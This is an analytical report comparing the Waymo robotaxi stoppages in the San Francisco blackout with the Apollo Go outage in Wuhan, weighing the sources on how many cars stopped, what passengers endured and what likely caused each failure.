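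Poor mobile connections may also have contributed to the delays. On 22 December, a Waymo spokesperson told reporters that the outage's effect on "local connectivity" had delayed some confirmations, according to Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) also reported that mobile networks had failed. In its January filing, Waymo attributed the delays to the number of requests and did not mention connections, and it has not explained the omission. If some cars lost their connection, they could have been stuck even when remote staff were free, and extra staff would not have helped them.

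The few early obstructions don't disprove Waymo's claim that conditions became much worse after 5 pm, because a fleet that was mostly working could still have caused them. The city has not published an hourly breakdown of its 42 incidents, which would show how sharply they increased.

Reports peaked between 6 pm and 8 pm, when Waymo had suspended service but was still clearing its cars from the streets. At 8:24 pm, Mawakana told Lurie that all cars were "pulled over or actively headed back to base", so some were still moving nearly two and a half hours later. Mass Transit noted that a widely shared video showed many Waymo cars standing with their indicators on near the company's depot at 14th and Folsom Streets. The return to the depots may have caused new jams.

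Some of the later reports may also concern cars that had stopped earlier. People do not usually call 311 the moment a car blocks their way, and the filing gives the time of the reports rather than the time each car stopped. But delay alone is unlikely to explain complaints that continued until just after 10 pm. Those complaints are also hard to reconcile with Mawakana's message, unless she meant only the locations that Lurie had sent her.

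Waymo was also slow to tell the public. At 4 pm its press office said that the cars were still serving the city, and it didn't announce the suspension until a little after 7 pm, according to Mission Local (2025). That was more than an hour after the time Waymo later gave the CPUC for the suspension.

### Who moved the stopped cars

City officials complained that police officers and firefighters had to act as roadside assistance for Waymo. Published figures differ on how often this happened. Carroll testified that police had helped to clear Waymo cars from at least four junctions, in some cases by calling the company or a tow truck, according to Landymore's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*.

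| Source | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, January filing | Cars that first responders disengaged and moved by hand | 2 |
| SFMTA | Incidents in which first responders documented relocating cars | At least 4 |
| Carroll, reported by Landymore | Junctions where police helped to clear cars | At least 4 |
| Waymo spokesperson, reported by KQED | Retrievals by Waymo crews or tow trucks | 62 |
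| SFCTA | All manual retrievals, including those by first responders | At least 63 |
| SFMTA, estimate from Waymo's percentages | All manual retrievals | Up to 64 |

The gap between two and four may arise partly because the city and Waymo counted different things. Firefighters first try to direct a car with hand signals. If that fails, they speak to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone, and a remote worker tries to reposition the car. If that also fails, the company releases control so that a firefighter can move it. City staff might record any of these steps as relocating a car, whereas Waymo counted only cars whose driving system someone had disengaged.

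Carroll's testimony suggests another explanation. If her four junctions are the same as the SFMTA's four incidents, the police may only have called for help in some of them. But she was describing the police, and firefighters moved the car at the substation, so the two lists may not match. Waymo may also have missed some cases. The safest reading is that first responders moved at least two cars themselves and helped to clear several more.

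Landymore also quoted Waymo's response to the complaint about roadside assistance. The company said that first responders had asked for the ability to move its cars, and that it did not want this to become the usual solution.

The totals of 62, 63 and 64 are easier to reconcile. The total of 62 leaves out two cars that first responders moved, which bring it to 64. The SFMTA also arrived at a maximum of 64, by taking 4% of the 1,593 stops. The SFCTA did not explain its figure of at least 63, but 63 is the highest number consistent with Waymo's statement that over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

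The SFMTA assumed that these retrievals were the long stoppages seen in the news and on social media. Some probably were, but the total includes parked cars that obstructed no one and excludes any car that blocked a junction for a long time and then drove off by itself. The number of retrievals therefore reflects the crews' workload better than it reflects how long cars obstructed the streets.

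## What police, passengers and reporters established about Wuhan

Outsiders have no dispatch records like San Francisco's for the night of 31 March 2026, so they have to reconstruct events from the police notice, a traffic officer's remarks on video and the accounts of a handful of passengers.

### The police notice

The traffic management bureau of the Wuhan police posted its notice on Weibo, a Chinese social network, early on 1 April. Police wrote that they had received one call after another about the stopped cars, and that their preliminary finding was a system failure. They reported no injuries and said traffic officers, transport officials and Apollo Go staff had gone to the scene.

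TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) reported that the cars began to stop at 8:57 pm. Caixin Global gave that as the time of the first call, which is more likely because at least two cars seem to have stopped earlier.

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 8:30 pm | A passenger surnamed Zhou gets into a car | City News Service |
| After 8:40 pm | Zhou's car stops on an elevated road | City News Service |
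| Around 8:45 pm | A car carrying a man surnamed Lu stops on the Third Ring Road | Worked out from Lu's statement to City News Service |
| 8:57 pm | Police receive the first call | Caixin Global |
| About 10:40 pm | Lu, still waiting, says he has been stuck for nearly two hours | City News Service |
| About 11 pm | Traffic officers reach Lu with an Apollo Go driver | City News Service |
| Early on 1 April | Police publish their notice | Caixin Global |

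The passengers' times are approximate, but a gap of ten or fifteen minutes before the first call is plausible. Lu, for example, contacted the company first and turned to the police only after waiting nearly an hour for its staff. It is unclear when the last car left the road.

"System failure" could refer to the software in the cars, the company's servers or the connection between them. Police reached this finding within hours while working with Baidu employees, who were probably the only people there who could read the cars' fault messages. The finding may therefore have come from Baidu, although police have not said so.

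### How many cars stopped

The notice apparently did not include the number of stopped cars. *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers* (2026), a Bloomberg report that drew on the notice and was published by Insurance Journal, described the number as unclear. The traffic officer separately gave a figure of at least 100, but Reuters did not report how the officer had arrived at it.

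Other outlets changed the figure or its source. AP's *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* attributed "more than 100" to the police statement, probably by mistake. The news service Internet Info Agency (2026) also linked its figure to the police but gave it as "up to 100", turning a minimum into a maximum.

TechNode reported dozens of stranded cars, citing witnesses and passengers, who could only have seen the cars near them. The Australian Computer Society's *System malfunction leaves robotaxis stranded in traffic* put the number in the hundreds. The Ifeng column of July 2026 gave a range of 80 to 100 without naming a source. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, also lists at least 100 on its *Entity* page for Baidu, but that entry is based on press reports rather than a new count.

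The officer's estimate of about 100 is the best available because the officer was involved in the police response. But it is one person's estimate, and the evidence does not support a more precise figure.

The share of the fleet affected is also unclear. According to an AI-generated summary on Caixin Global's page, Apollo Go had more than 1,000 cars in Wuhan in late 2024. AP wrote that Baidu operated hundreds there, out of more than 1,000 in all. By the first figure, 100 cars would be less than a tenth of the city's fleet, but by AP's the share could be considerably larger. Neither outlet reported how many cars were on the road that Tuesday evening. Cars parked or waiting at the kerb could have had the same fault without anyone calling the police.

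### What passengers reported

City News Service and Wang appear to have interviewed the same passenger, Lu Guanggu, who was stuck on the elevated Third Ring Road. He told City News Service that large trucks were speeding past on both sides. His video showed the car's system repeatedly disconnecting his calls to the number on the rear-seat screen. He eventually reached customer service on its public phone line, where someone promised to send a specialist. Nobody came for nearly an hour, and he called the police.

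The two reports differ on whether the car's SOS system ever worked. Lu told City News Service that it was useless, while Wang wrote that the car left the main carriageway only after the system had responded. Both could be true if the SOS call got through only at about the time the Apollo Go driver arrived with the police. By Lu's own times, he spent somewhat more than two hours in the stopped car, longer than the nearly two hours that press reports usually give as the longest wait.

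Zhou was also on an elevated road and did not dare to get out. She said the car kept warning her of a problem and advising her not to open the door. After many attempts through the car's emergency contact and the app, she reached someone who promised help, but an hour and a half later nobody had come. Passing traffic police rescued her.

Bloomberg interviewed a 26-year-old livestreamer who gave his name as Luka. About 15 minutes into his trip, the car stopped suddenly on an expressway. He needed more than a dozen calls over 30 minutes to reach customer service, and staff told him to stay in the car. After an hour there, he called the police, who arranged for someone to drive the car to a place where he could get out.

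One passenger had an easier time. In a Red Star News account carried by FintecDaily, the passenger said that the car hesitated as it set off, then turned a corner and stopped. The screen showed a message about a fault in the driving system, with instructions to stay belted and wait five minutes for staff. After ten minutes without help, the passenger pressed the SOS button on the ceiling, and an agent answered within seconds. The agent offered a refund and said the passenger could get out before the staff arrived, and the door opened normally.

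Ifeng described a passenger whose SOS calls the system cut off and who dialled the hotline more than 20 times before anyone answered. Reporters often left passengers unnamed, so this may be one of the passengers already mentioned, and there may be fewer witnesses than press accounts.

These accounts cannot show how long passengers typically waited, because people stuck on an elevated road for two hours were more likely to post videos and be contacted by reporters than people who got out on a side street after ten minutes. Some of the stopped cars may also have been empty, and neither Baidu nor the police have said how many had passengers.

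Timing could explain the difference between getting an answer in seconds and getting none for half an hour. If 60 stranded passengers each redialed every two minutes, the support line would receive 30 calls a minute. Ten agents spending three minutes on each call could answer only three or four a minute. Most callers would fail to get through, while someone who called before the rush would be answered at once. These numbers are illustrative because Baidu has not disclosed how many people were answering calls.

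If 20 field staff each needed half an hour to reach and move a stopped car, clearing 100 cars would take two and a half hours. The long waits would make sense if Apollo Go had far fewer field staff on duty than stopped cars.

### Doors and compensation

The traffic officer said that the car doors could be opened, and Lu and the Red Star News passenger confirmed this for their own cars. According to the officer, some passengers hesitated to get out into heavy traffic and called the police instead. Several headlines nevertheless described the passengers as trapped, which could suggest that the doors had locked.

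Passengers on an elevated road were also at risk if they stayed belted in, as the screen advised, because other vehicles might hit the stationary car. The advice was probably still right for most of them, since the car offered some protection. It was less useful on an ordinary street, where a passenger could step out onto the pavement, as the Red Star News passenger eventually did.

When Apollo Go cars returned to the streets of Guangdong province from late May, they carried a new card showing where to find the emergency door release and the escape hammer, according to Wang Tiemei (王铁梅, 2026) in *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑*, an article on a self-publishing platform. The card would help someone whose door did not open, but it would not have helped much with the problem that Lu, Zhou and Luka described.

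Compensation varied among passengers. Lu received a free ride, another free trip and two vouchers for 20 yuan each, and told Wang that this did not make up for the lost time and distress. Apollo Go charged Zhou the full fare, and she said customer service did not mention compensation. A passenger who had been stuck on an elevated road told Wang Tiemei that the company had sent only a half-price coupon. Lu's vouchers were worth several trips, since a 10 km ride cost only 4 to 16 yuan, but 40 yuan is very little for two hours on an expressway.

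### Cars hit from behind

Police did not mention collisions in the notice, at least in the versions the press carried. The main evidence of collisions is the online video that Wang mentioned, but Wang did not describe any particular crash or say whether anyone had verified the clips.

Other reports are weaker. Internet Info Agency wrote on 2 April that the stopped cars had caused rear-end collisions on the Third Ring Road. The AI-generated summary on Caixin Global's page also mentions minor collisions, but it may misstate the article. In July, Ifeng's columnist wrote of several crashes in which drivers could not avoid the stopped cars in time, again without citing a source.

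Together, the reports make it likely that a few such crashes happened, but they do not establish how many, how fast the cars were going or how much damage resulted. Police said in the early hours of 1 April that there were no injuries. That is compatible with minor crashes, but it would not include an injury noticed later. Ifeng's columnist, writing three months later, did not mention any injuries.

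Crashes like these are easy to explain, since TechNode reported that some cars had stopped in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing. At 80 km/h, a driver with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds travels about 33 metres before braking and needs roughly another 35 metres to stop on a dry road, so hazard lights give enough warning if the driver can see them from 70 metres away. If a van in front hides the stopped car and then swerves around it, the driver behind may have much less room to stop.

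### Who explained the cause, and how they knew

Several people have offered explanations, and some of them were in a better position to know than others.

| Explanation | Who gave it | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| A system failure | Police, in the notice | Official but preliminary, and broad enough to cover almost any technical fault |
| A "network fault" | An Apollo Go customer service worker, according to the Red Star News passenger | From inside the company, but second-hand and possibly from a script |
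| A "network issue" | An automated voice message in Lu's car, according to Wang | From the company's own system, but a stock phrase |
| A breakdown in communication between the cars and the backend (the company's servers) | Zhu Xichan of Tongji University | An expert's judgement, made without access to the cars' data |
| A lost cloud connection that made the cars stop where they were | Ifeng's columnist | Stated as fact with no source |
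| A safety self-check | An unnamed industry source, speaking to The Paper | An informed guess from outside the company |

The two network messages are the closest thing to a statement from Baidu about the cause. They support each other only weakly, because staff and automated systems may have used the same prepared wording. The screen in the Red Star News passenger's car also showed a different message, about a fault in the driving system, which may have been the car's standard text for any unplanned stop.

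The self-check and network explanations could both be true. The industry source suggested that the cars had stopped as a precaution after encountering an unexpected situation. That account does not identify the situation, which could have been a lost connection.

The press became more certain about the cause as the months passed, although no new evidence had emerged. In the first days, Zhu called a communication breakdown more likely than a failure of the driving software, and Internet Info Agency's experts also considered it the probable cause. By July, Ifeng's columnist presented it as fact. A 3 August Ifeng news item, based on another outlet's report, mentioned a cloud system failure as if this were common knowledge.

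### What the passengers' accounts suggest

Some details in the accounts help to narrow down the possibilities, even though the passengers were not trying to diagnose the fault.

Lu and Luka both reached customer service and the police by phone while they were stuck, so the public mobile network was working at least where they were. This makes a general failure of mobile coverage unlikely. Any communication fault was probably on Baidu's side or in the connection between its servers and the mobile operators.

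The Red Star News passenger's SOS call got through within seconds, so at least one car could still carry a voice call. If the SOS and driving systems shared a mobile link, that car had not lost its link completely, and the trouble lay in the servers or software behind it. But the two systems may have used separate connections, and Baidu has not described the design.

The app kept showing Lu's trip as active while his car stood still. This would happen if the servers had stopped receiving or processing updates from the car and kept displaying its last known status. A fault in the car's driving software alone would not necessarily cause this, because the car could still have reported that it had stopped.

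People drove some of the cars away. Luka said someone drove his car to a safe place, and an Apollo Go driver came to Lu's car. The steering, brakes and motor evidently worked, at least in Luka's car, which suggests the fault was in software or communications.

Zhou's car repeatedly warned her of a problem, and the Red Star News passenger noticed that the car was hesitant from the start, so the trouble may have begun before the final stop in both cases. An unstable connection or a developing fault in the car's own software could explain this.

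A fault in Baidu's servers, or in the cars' connection to them, would explain most of these details better than separate faults in individual cars. But the details come from three or four passengers, when about 100 cars stopped, and some have more than one possible explanation.

### How a lost connection could stop a hundred cars

A Level 4 car does not need the internet to steer or brake, but losing its connection could still stop it. The following sequence describes how driverless fleets can work in general. Baidu has not confirmed that Apollo Go works this way.

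1. The car drives with its own sensors and computers but keeps a mobile data link to the company's servers. Over this link it reports its position and condition, and it receives trip details, map updates and help from remote staff.
2. The car and the servers exchange short messages at regular intervals, which allows either side to detect a break.
3. If no message arrives for longer than a set limit, the car's software treats the link as lost. From then on, remote staff could not help if the car met something it could not handle.
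4. The software ends the trip as a precaution and puts the car into a minimal risk condition. Depending on the design, the car pulls over or stops where it is.
5. All the cars follow the same rule and depend on the same servers. If the servers fail, many cars reach the time limit at about the same moment and stop.
6. The failure also prevents staff from restarting or steering the cars remotely, so someone has to go to each one.

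The rule is reasonable for a single car that loses its signal in a tunnel, but if the servers fail, it makes many cars fail at once.

Coincidence cannot explain the stoppages. If 500 cars were on the road and each had a one in 1,000 chance of breaking down in any given hour, independently of the others, one car would stop every two hours on average. A hundred stops in an evening would be practically impossible without a common cause.

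In San Francisco in 2022, cars from Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, lost contact with the company's servers at least four times within a few months, and each time they could not move for long periods. Nearly 60 lost contact on 28 June alone, according to *When Self-Driving Cars Won't Drive*, a summary of reporting by Wired. The Cruise outages are good evidence that a lost connection can immobilise many cars at once, but they do not establish that this happened in Wuhan.

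Other shared faults could have caused the same stoppage. A company can send a faulty software update or map to many cars at once, and each car might then stop when its own checks failed. FintecDaily noted that several Apollo Go cars stalled in Wuhan in July 2024 and caused a jam, and that a map fault led to a suspension the following month. A server failure could also have cut off a service the cars needed to continue, even with the mobile link intact. Passengers would probably have heard "network fault" in that case too.

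A lost connection also does not fully explain why the cars stopped in their lanes. A car with working sensors and software can change lanes and pull over without a server. Apollo Go may have programmed its cars to stop in the lane, which would make the blocked expressways partly the result of a design decision. Some elevated sections may have had no shoulder to pull onto. Or the fault may have also affected the driving software, so that the cars could not safely change lanes.

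The cars' logs could resolve most of this uncertainty. They would normally record when the last message from the servers arrived, which fault the software detected and when the car began to brake. If the messages stopped first, and at the same time in nearly every car, the connection or the servers were the cause. If the stops followed a software or map download, the download would be the more likely cause. Baidu presumably has these records, and investigators may have them too.

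### Baidu's public statements

On the night of the outage, an Apollo Go customer service representative told City News Service that staff could look into a problem only with the car's number, and claimed not to know of a widespread malfunction. Baidu did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment and did not immediately reply to Reuters or AP. Over the following days, customer service agents remained the main source of information from the company. They told callers that service was suspended but did not explain what had gone wrong.

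Robin Li, Baidu's founder and chief executive, came closest to discussing the outage on 18 May, when the company presented its first-quarter results to investors. In prepared remarks reproduced in Benzinga's *Full Transcript* (2026), he mentioned "system and operational complexities that only emerge at larger scale" and said that Baidu handled such situations with rigour and used them to strengthen its operations. He was probably referring to Wuhan, where a hundred of Baidu's cars had stopped at once seven weeks earlier, but he named neither the city nor the outage. In the same remarks, he called Apollo Go's safety record "industry leading".

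Baidu said more about claims it considered false. Wang Tiemei wrote that a wave of malicious complaints and misinformation, some of it from paid posters, had followed the outage, and that Baidu had reported this to the police. On 23 July, Apollo Go's legal department announced a lawsuit over audio clips that linked driverless taxis to missing people, according to TMTPost's *萝卜快跑：已确定不实信息音频传播事件侵权主体，并已依法提起诉讼* (2026). The company said the clips had no factual basis and accused their makers of using sensational stories to attract views. The lawsuit did not concern the cause of the outage.

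On 18 August, as some Wuhan residents were able to book rides again, Apollo Go updated the risk notice in its booking software. According to a Consumer Daily article republished by FintecDaily, the notice describes the technology as still in testing and validation. It lists network faults, interrupted communications, hacking and power failures among the known risks, and says that anyone who orders a ride accepts them. The list would cover almost any explanation of the Wuhan outage. It looks like a legal precaution and does not amount to an admission of any particular cause.

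On 26 August, the Chinese outlet 今朝新闻 sent Apollo Go questions about its corrective work in Wuhan. It had received no answer when it published.

Baidu's third-quarter results, published on 16 November, did not fill the gap. According to *百度Q3财报* (杨亮 [Yang Liang], 2026), the company reported robotaxi progress in Shenzhen, Dubai, London and Hong Kong and said it had maintained an excellent safety record. The next day, Li told a business summit in Shenzhen that robotaxis were about ten times safer than human drivers (Gasgoo, *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record*, 2026). Gasgoo's report did not include the data behind the comparison. If Li meant crashes or injuries, the Wuhan outage would hardly affect the figure, because a car that blocks a lane for two hours without a collision does not raise the crash rate.

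虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), a business analysis dated 27 November, noted that Wuhan was missing from the quarterly robotaxi update and described the March event only as an abnormal stoppage of multiple cars. By that date, neither Baidu nor the Wuhan authorities had published an explanation of the cause.

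## Which outage was larger, and what passengers went through

The San Francisco outage was larger when measured by cars or stops. Writers often call Wuhan the larger failure, which fits the passengers' accounts. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026), for instance, called the San Francisco outage "less dramatic". The table labels each figure with its source.

| Measure | San Francisco | Wuhan |
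|---|---|---|
| Vehicles affected | 829 cars in the blackout area, 1,593 stops (company figure); number of cars that stopped (unknown) | At least 100 (official figure, from one traffic officer) |
| Share of the local fleet | About 83% or more entered the area (company figure divided by a press estimate); share that stopped (unknown) | Roughly 10% to 20% (official figure divided by press estimates) |
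| Cars that someone had to retrieve | 64, some of them parked out of traffic (company figure) | Probably most of the 100, but nobody has published a count (unknown) |
| Length of stops | At least two minutes each (company figure); average and longest (unknown) | Up to about two hours (press report); average (unknown) |
| Type of road | City streets and junctions (official records) | City streets, expressways and elevated roads (press report) |
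| Passengers on board | Some (company statement); number (unknown) | Some (official statement); number (unknown) |
| Injuries | Unknown | None by early on 1 April (official figure) |
| Collisions | Unknown | At least three (press report) |
| Service suspension | About a day (company figure) | About four months, then a partial restart (press report) |

### Why the headline numbers do not match

California counts every qualifying stop of two minutes or more, so a Waymo car that waited three minutes for an answer at each of five junctions adds five to the total of 1,593. The officer in Wuhan estimated the number of cars, so an Apollo Go car that stood on an expressway for two hours adds one. The Wuhan figure probably omits any car that paused for three minutes and drove on, because nobody would have called the police about it.

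Under California's rule, Wuhan's 100 cars would have produced about 100 stops, a sixteenth of San Francisco's total. The number would be higher if other cars had short stops that nobody reported.

A stricter count would include only the cars that could not leave until someone came for them. San Francisco had at most 64 of these. Wuhan police described the Apollo Go cars as unable to move, so most of the hundred probably had to be driven or towed away, although some may have restarted once the fault cleared. By this measure the two outages were similar in size, with Wuhan's probably somewhat larger.

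More cars almost certainly stopped in San Francisco than the 100 estimated in Wuhan, though most of the San Francisco cars stopped for a much shorter time. Waymo has not disclosed how many different cars made the 1,593 stops, but if each stopped five times, there were about 320 cars. If there were only 100, each would have had to stop about 16 times in eleven hours. Even if half the stops had nothing to do with the blackout, 100 cars would have needed about eight stops each to account for the rest.

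### How large the two fleets were

Fortune (2025) wrote that Waymo had hundreds of cars in San Francisco, and the local news site Hoodline (2025) put the fleet at 800 to 1,000. Waymo counted 829 cars in the blackout area alone, so the fleet had at least that many. If it had no more than 1,000, at least 83% of the fleet entered the area at some point between noon and 11 pm.

That percentage is the share of the fleet that the blackout could have affected, since some of the cars may have crossed the area in the early afternoon without trouble. The 64 retrieved cars were 6% to 8% of the fleet.

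Estimates for Wuhan vary more. The AI-generated summary on Caixin Global's page says the city had more than 1,000 cars in late 2024, while AP reported hundreds. The lower estimate fits the other evidence better. Bloomberg's report in Insurance Journal gave Apollo Go only "hundreds of vehicles" across all its cities. A Consumer Daily article that FintecDaily republished in September 2026 said the fleets of China's leading operators, including Apollo Go, had each passed 1,000 cars in 2026. If Apollo Go passed 1,000 only in 2026, it could not have had more than that in Wuhan alone in late 2024.

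The officer said at least 100 cars stopped. That is at least a tenth of the fleet if Apollo Go had 1,000 cars in Wuhan, a fifth if it had 500 (a reasonable reading of "hundreds"), and a third if it had 300. The share of cars on the road that evening must have been higher, unless the whole fleet was out.

Wuhan therefore probably lost a larger part of its fleet to long breakdowns than San Francisco did, but San Francisco's cars were much closer together. Apollo Go's zone in Wuhan covers about 3,000 square kilometres, roughly 25 times the area of San Francisco. Stanford CIS, an internet and society research centre at Stanford Law School, compared the two services and noted that several Waymo cars travelling near one another were a much more common sight than several Apollo cars. When cars in a dense fleet stop, several are more likely to be at the same junction.

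### How the ranking changes with the measure

San Francisco had far more stops and almost certainly more stopped cars. Wuhan probably had more cars that needed retrieval, and a larger share of its fleet broke down.

It is unclear in which city cars stood still for more time in total. If the hundred Wuhan cars stood for an average of one hour each, their total was 100 hours, and San Francisco's total was higher if its stops averaged more than 3.8 minutes. If the Wuhan average was two hours, the San Francisco average would have to exceed 7.5 minutes. Waymo has released no average, but a few long stops would raise its total considerably. If the 64 retrieved cars waited an hour each and every other stop lasted only the two-minute minimum, the total would be about 115 hours.

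This measure counts all stationary time equally, although an hour stopped on an expressway with a passenger inside is more dangerous than an hour stopped empty at the kerb. Thirty waits of two minutes each are also easier to tolerate than one wait of an hour.

Passengers in Wuhan reported being stuck in stopped cars for much longer than those in San Francisco. Several described waits of one and a half to two hours, while the only San Francisco rider to give a detailed account reported waiting a few minutes. Waymo has not said how long its riders waited.

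Wuhan's shutdown also lasted far longer. Waymo's pause ended on Sunday afternoon, according to Fortune, while Apollo Go's suspension in Wuhan lasted 124 days, counting from 1 April to the first reports of a restart. When it restarted, Apollo Go kept to suburban roads and avoided the crowded centre, according to industry insiders in the Consumer Daily article. Waymo's pause did extend well beyond the blackout area, since a notice in its app covered the Bay Area and at least seven cities.

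Apollo Go lost far more rides than Waymo. Waymo was providing over a million trips a month in California, or about 35,000 a day, so it probably lost fewer than that in a one-day pause in the Bay Area. The Consumer Daily article gives a peak of 20 trips a day for each Apollo Go car in Wuhan. Assuming 500 cars and half the peak rate, Apollo Go lost about 620,000 rides over 124 days without service. This estimate is rough, but better fleet figures would not close the gap.

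The length of a suspension also depends on decisions made afterwards. Reuters' *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) linked the continued halt in Wuhan to the local authorities' investigation. The cause of Waymo's stoppages was known and mostly went away when the power came back, and no agency kept its cars off the road. The four-month suspension is a good measure of how much the outage harmed Apollo Go and its customers, but it doesn't reliably show how much of Wuhan came to a standstill on 31 March.

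San Francisco's outage was larger, with more stops and, very probably, more stopped cars. Wuhan's was more severe because the known waits were longer, the roads were more dangerous and the service took months to return.

### What San Francisco riders experienced

Michele Riva, a 30-year-old AI engineer, was riding home in a Waymo on the Saturday evening. The car drove normally through a quieter area, even with people crossing the street, according to Mijares Torres in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (2025). A minute from his destination, it stopped without warning at a busy junction where the traffic lights were out.

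Riva stayed in the car for a couple of minutes to see what would happen. He tried to reach customer support for about three minutes, but other passengers' calls had overwhelmed the service, and he gave up. He then walked the last couple of blocks. Riva guessed that the number of pedestrians had confused the car. He was not angry, called the stop "better safe than sorry" and tried to book another Waymo the next day.

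His experience may not be typical, because he was close to home, on an ordinary street, and already liked the technology. A rider with heavy luggage or limited mobility could have found the same stop much harder. Other transport was also limited, as Bay Area Rapid Transit and Muni's light rail had reduced service during the blackout, according to Axios.

The CPUC judge asked Waymo whether there had been passengers in the stopped cars and, if so, how they got out safely. Waymo's lawyer acknowledged at the CPUC conference on 9 January that some riders had been "inconvenienced by trips that could not be completed". In its written answer three weeks later, Waymo described its general exit and support procedures but did not say how many passengers had been in the stopped cars. The company could presumably calculate that number by matching its stop logs with its trip records.

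Waymo told reporters that most active trips had finished before the cars returned to depots or pulled over. Its witness at the March hearing said that it let trips in progress continue after requests to remote staff surged at 5 pm, The Voice of San Francisco reported. This indirect evidence suggests that riders were most likely to be in stopped cars between about 5 and 6 pm. Complaints to the city peaked between 6 and 8 pm, when Waymo had stopped taking new trips, so many of the cars that drew those complaints may have been empty.

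### Instructions, exits and help

Both companies advised riders to stay belted in, though Waymo lets them leave if they think that is better. Waymo gives exit instructions in its app, online help centre and a safety video, on the car's screen and through Rider Support. One Apollo Go agent told a passenger he could get out, but another agent told Luka, the livestreamer on the expressway, to stay in the car.

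In both cities, the doors opened for the passengers who described trying them. In San Francisco, Riva could get out and walk home, but a passenger on Wuhan's elevated Third Ring Road would have stepped out among trucks.

The causes of the two outages help to explain this. Waymo's backlog mainly held up cars at dark traffic lights on ordinary streets, where people can usually reach a pavement. The Wuhan fault could stop a car anywhere, and Stanford CIS found Apollo's cars active on freeways "in a way that Waymo robotaxis were not". But Waymo was already using some freeways by December 2025, since Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell mentioned its plans to add more in 2026. A different fault could therefore have left its riders in the same position as the riders in Wuhan.

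Support lines were overloaded in both cities. Riva mentions no contact from Waymo's Rider Support, which is supposed to reach out to passengers after an interrupted trip. The software may not have treated a car waiting for an answer as an interrupted trip, or the staff may have been too busy to call.

In Wuhan, passengers who reached an agent did not necessarily get help. ACS quoted a post on the social network Rednote by a passenger who spent more than 90 minutes on an overpass. The passenger began calling at 9 pm, and each agent who answered said a specialist was on the way. After 10:30 pm the order was cancelled while the passenger was still sitting among dump trucks. This passenger may be one of those whom reporters interviewed.

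Riva left without help. In Wuhan, the police rescued some passengers or arranged for someone to move their car. An AP report in the American newspaper The Republic cited media accounts of multiple rescues. People on elevated roads needed someone to stop the traffic or drive the car away, even if they could open the door and use their phone.

### Effects on other people

The evidence of harm to people outside the cars is much better for San Francisco than for Wuhan. City records list a 40-minute delay to an ambulance and a 41-minute delay to a Muni vehicle. Fortune also spoke to Tyler Cervini, who had called an Uber to the airport because the blackout had closed his train station. His driver had to swerve through five Waymo cars crowding the junction outside his apartment.

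In Wuhan, the main reported danger was to other drivers. CarExpert's *China suspends robotaxi permits after mass outage* cited the trade publication Automotive World for at least three road accidents linked to the stoppage. This count is more specific than earlier reports of cars hit from behind, but it is second-hand and gives no locations or injuries. Waymo's January filing mentions no collisions or injuries in San Francisco, but the judge had not asked about them.

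TechNode reported widespread congestion in Wuhan, but no public record lists delayed buses, ambulances or fire engines there. About 100 cars stopped on city streets and expressways, so some delays are likely, and no cases are known probably because the records were not published.

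## What outside experts concluded, and what later events tested

In San Francisco, an event outside Waymo's control caused its cars to send more requests for help than its remote staff could answer. In Wuhan, by contrast, the fault appears to have been in Baidu's system, probably in its servers or their connection to the cars, though neither Baidu nor the authorities have confirmed this.

A fleet recovers differently when its remote support is overloaded than when it is cut off. An overloaded support team still answers, but late, so most of Waymo's cars eventually drove on by themselves. A failed server or data link, by contrast, cuts off all remote help at once.

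Waymo bears some responsibility for the stoppages even though a blackout triggered them. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who specialises in automated driving, called the junctions without working traffic lights unusual "but still foreseeable" in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a blog post he wrote within three days of the blackout. A federal advisory committee had recommended "break-the-glass plans for emergencies" in late 2024. Smith and a colleague, Matthew Wansley, had also called for companies to plan for overwhelmed remote assistants and retrieval crews, a situation close to what happened in San Francisco.

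### Whether the outages share a structure

Several commentators traced the outages to the way companies run robotaxi fleets. Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) argued that centralised cloud systems make robotaxis especially vulnerable to mass shutdowns. The Next Web (2026) called the Wuhan outage a "correlated failure", in which every vehicle fails in the same way at the same time, and said conventional transport has no equivalent. The engineer who blogs as Vonng also blamed a centrally controlled design for the scale of the Wuhan outage, but labelled this an inference from public information.

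The argument combines two claims: that many cars rely on one remote resource, and that they stop where they are when it is unavailable.

The first claim is true of San Francisco and probably of Wuhan, though Waymo's cars shared a pool of people and Baidu's probably shared servers. The cloud explanation therefore fits Wuhan better. Waymo has reported no server failure, and extra servers would not have provided more people to answer its cars' requests. A single fault can also disable conventional transport, as when a signalling failure stops every train on a line, but robotaxis stop on roads that everyone else is using.

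The Next Web attributed the milder outcome in San Francisco partly to Waymo having "safety drivers available remotely", in contrast to Baidu's "fully driverless" fleet. This reverses the two companies' roles, since Baidu's remote staff can drive a car and Waymo's only advise. Smith, in *Comparing Robotaxis*, described this difference between the remote staffs after riding with both companies in early 2025.

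Smith's rides also suggest how much an Apollo Go car may need its remote driver. On one congested freeway, his car got stuck between two merging streams of traffic, and he suspected that a remote driver had freed it. On another, it stopped abruptly near an exit, and an automated voice told him not to get out.

The second claim has stronger support, because cars in both cities stopped in live lanes. Smith had raised this problem before either outage. He did not know what a Waymo car does while it waits for advice, or what an Apollo Go car does if its remote driver fails to respond. A car that keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition counts as Level 4. Smith thinks Level 3 is arguably the better label for a car that simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not.

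Whether the cars qualify as Level 4 depends on what counts as a minimal risk condition. Smith noted that the standard example has always been a stop on the shoulder or elsewhere outside the active lane, and he has spent four years pushing SAE International to set a minimum requirement. By his test, both outages cast doubt on the Level 4 label. But reclassifying the cars would not make them safer, because a robotaxi has no driver to take over.

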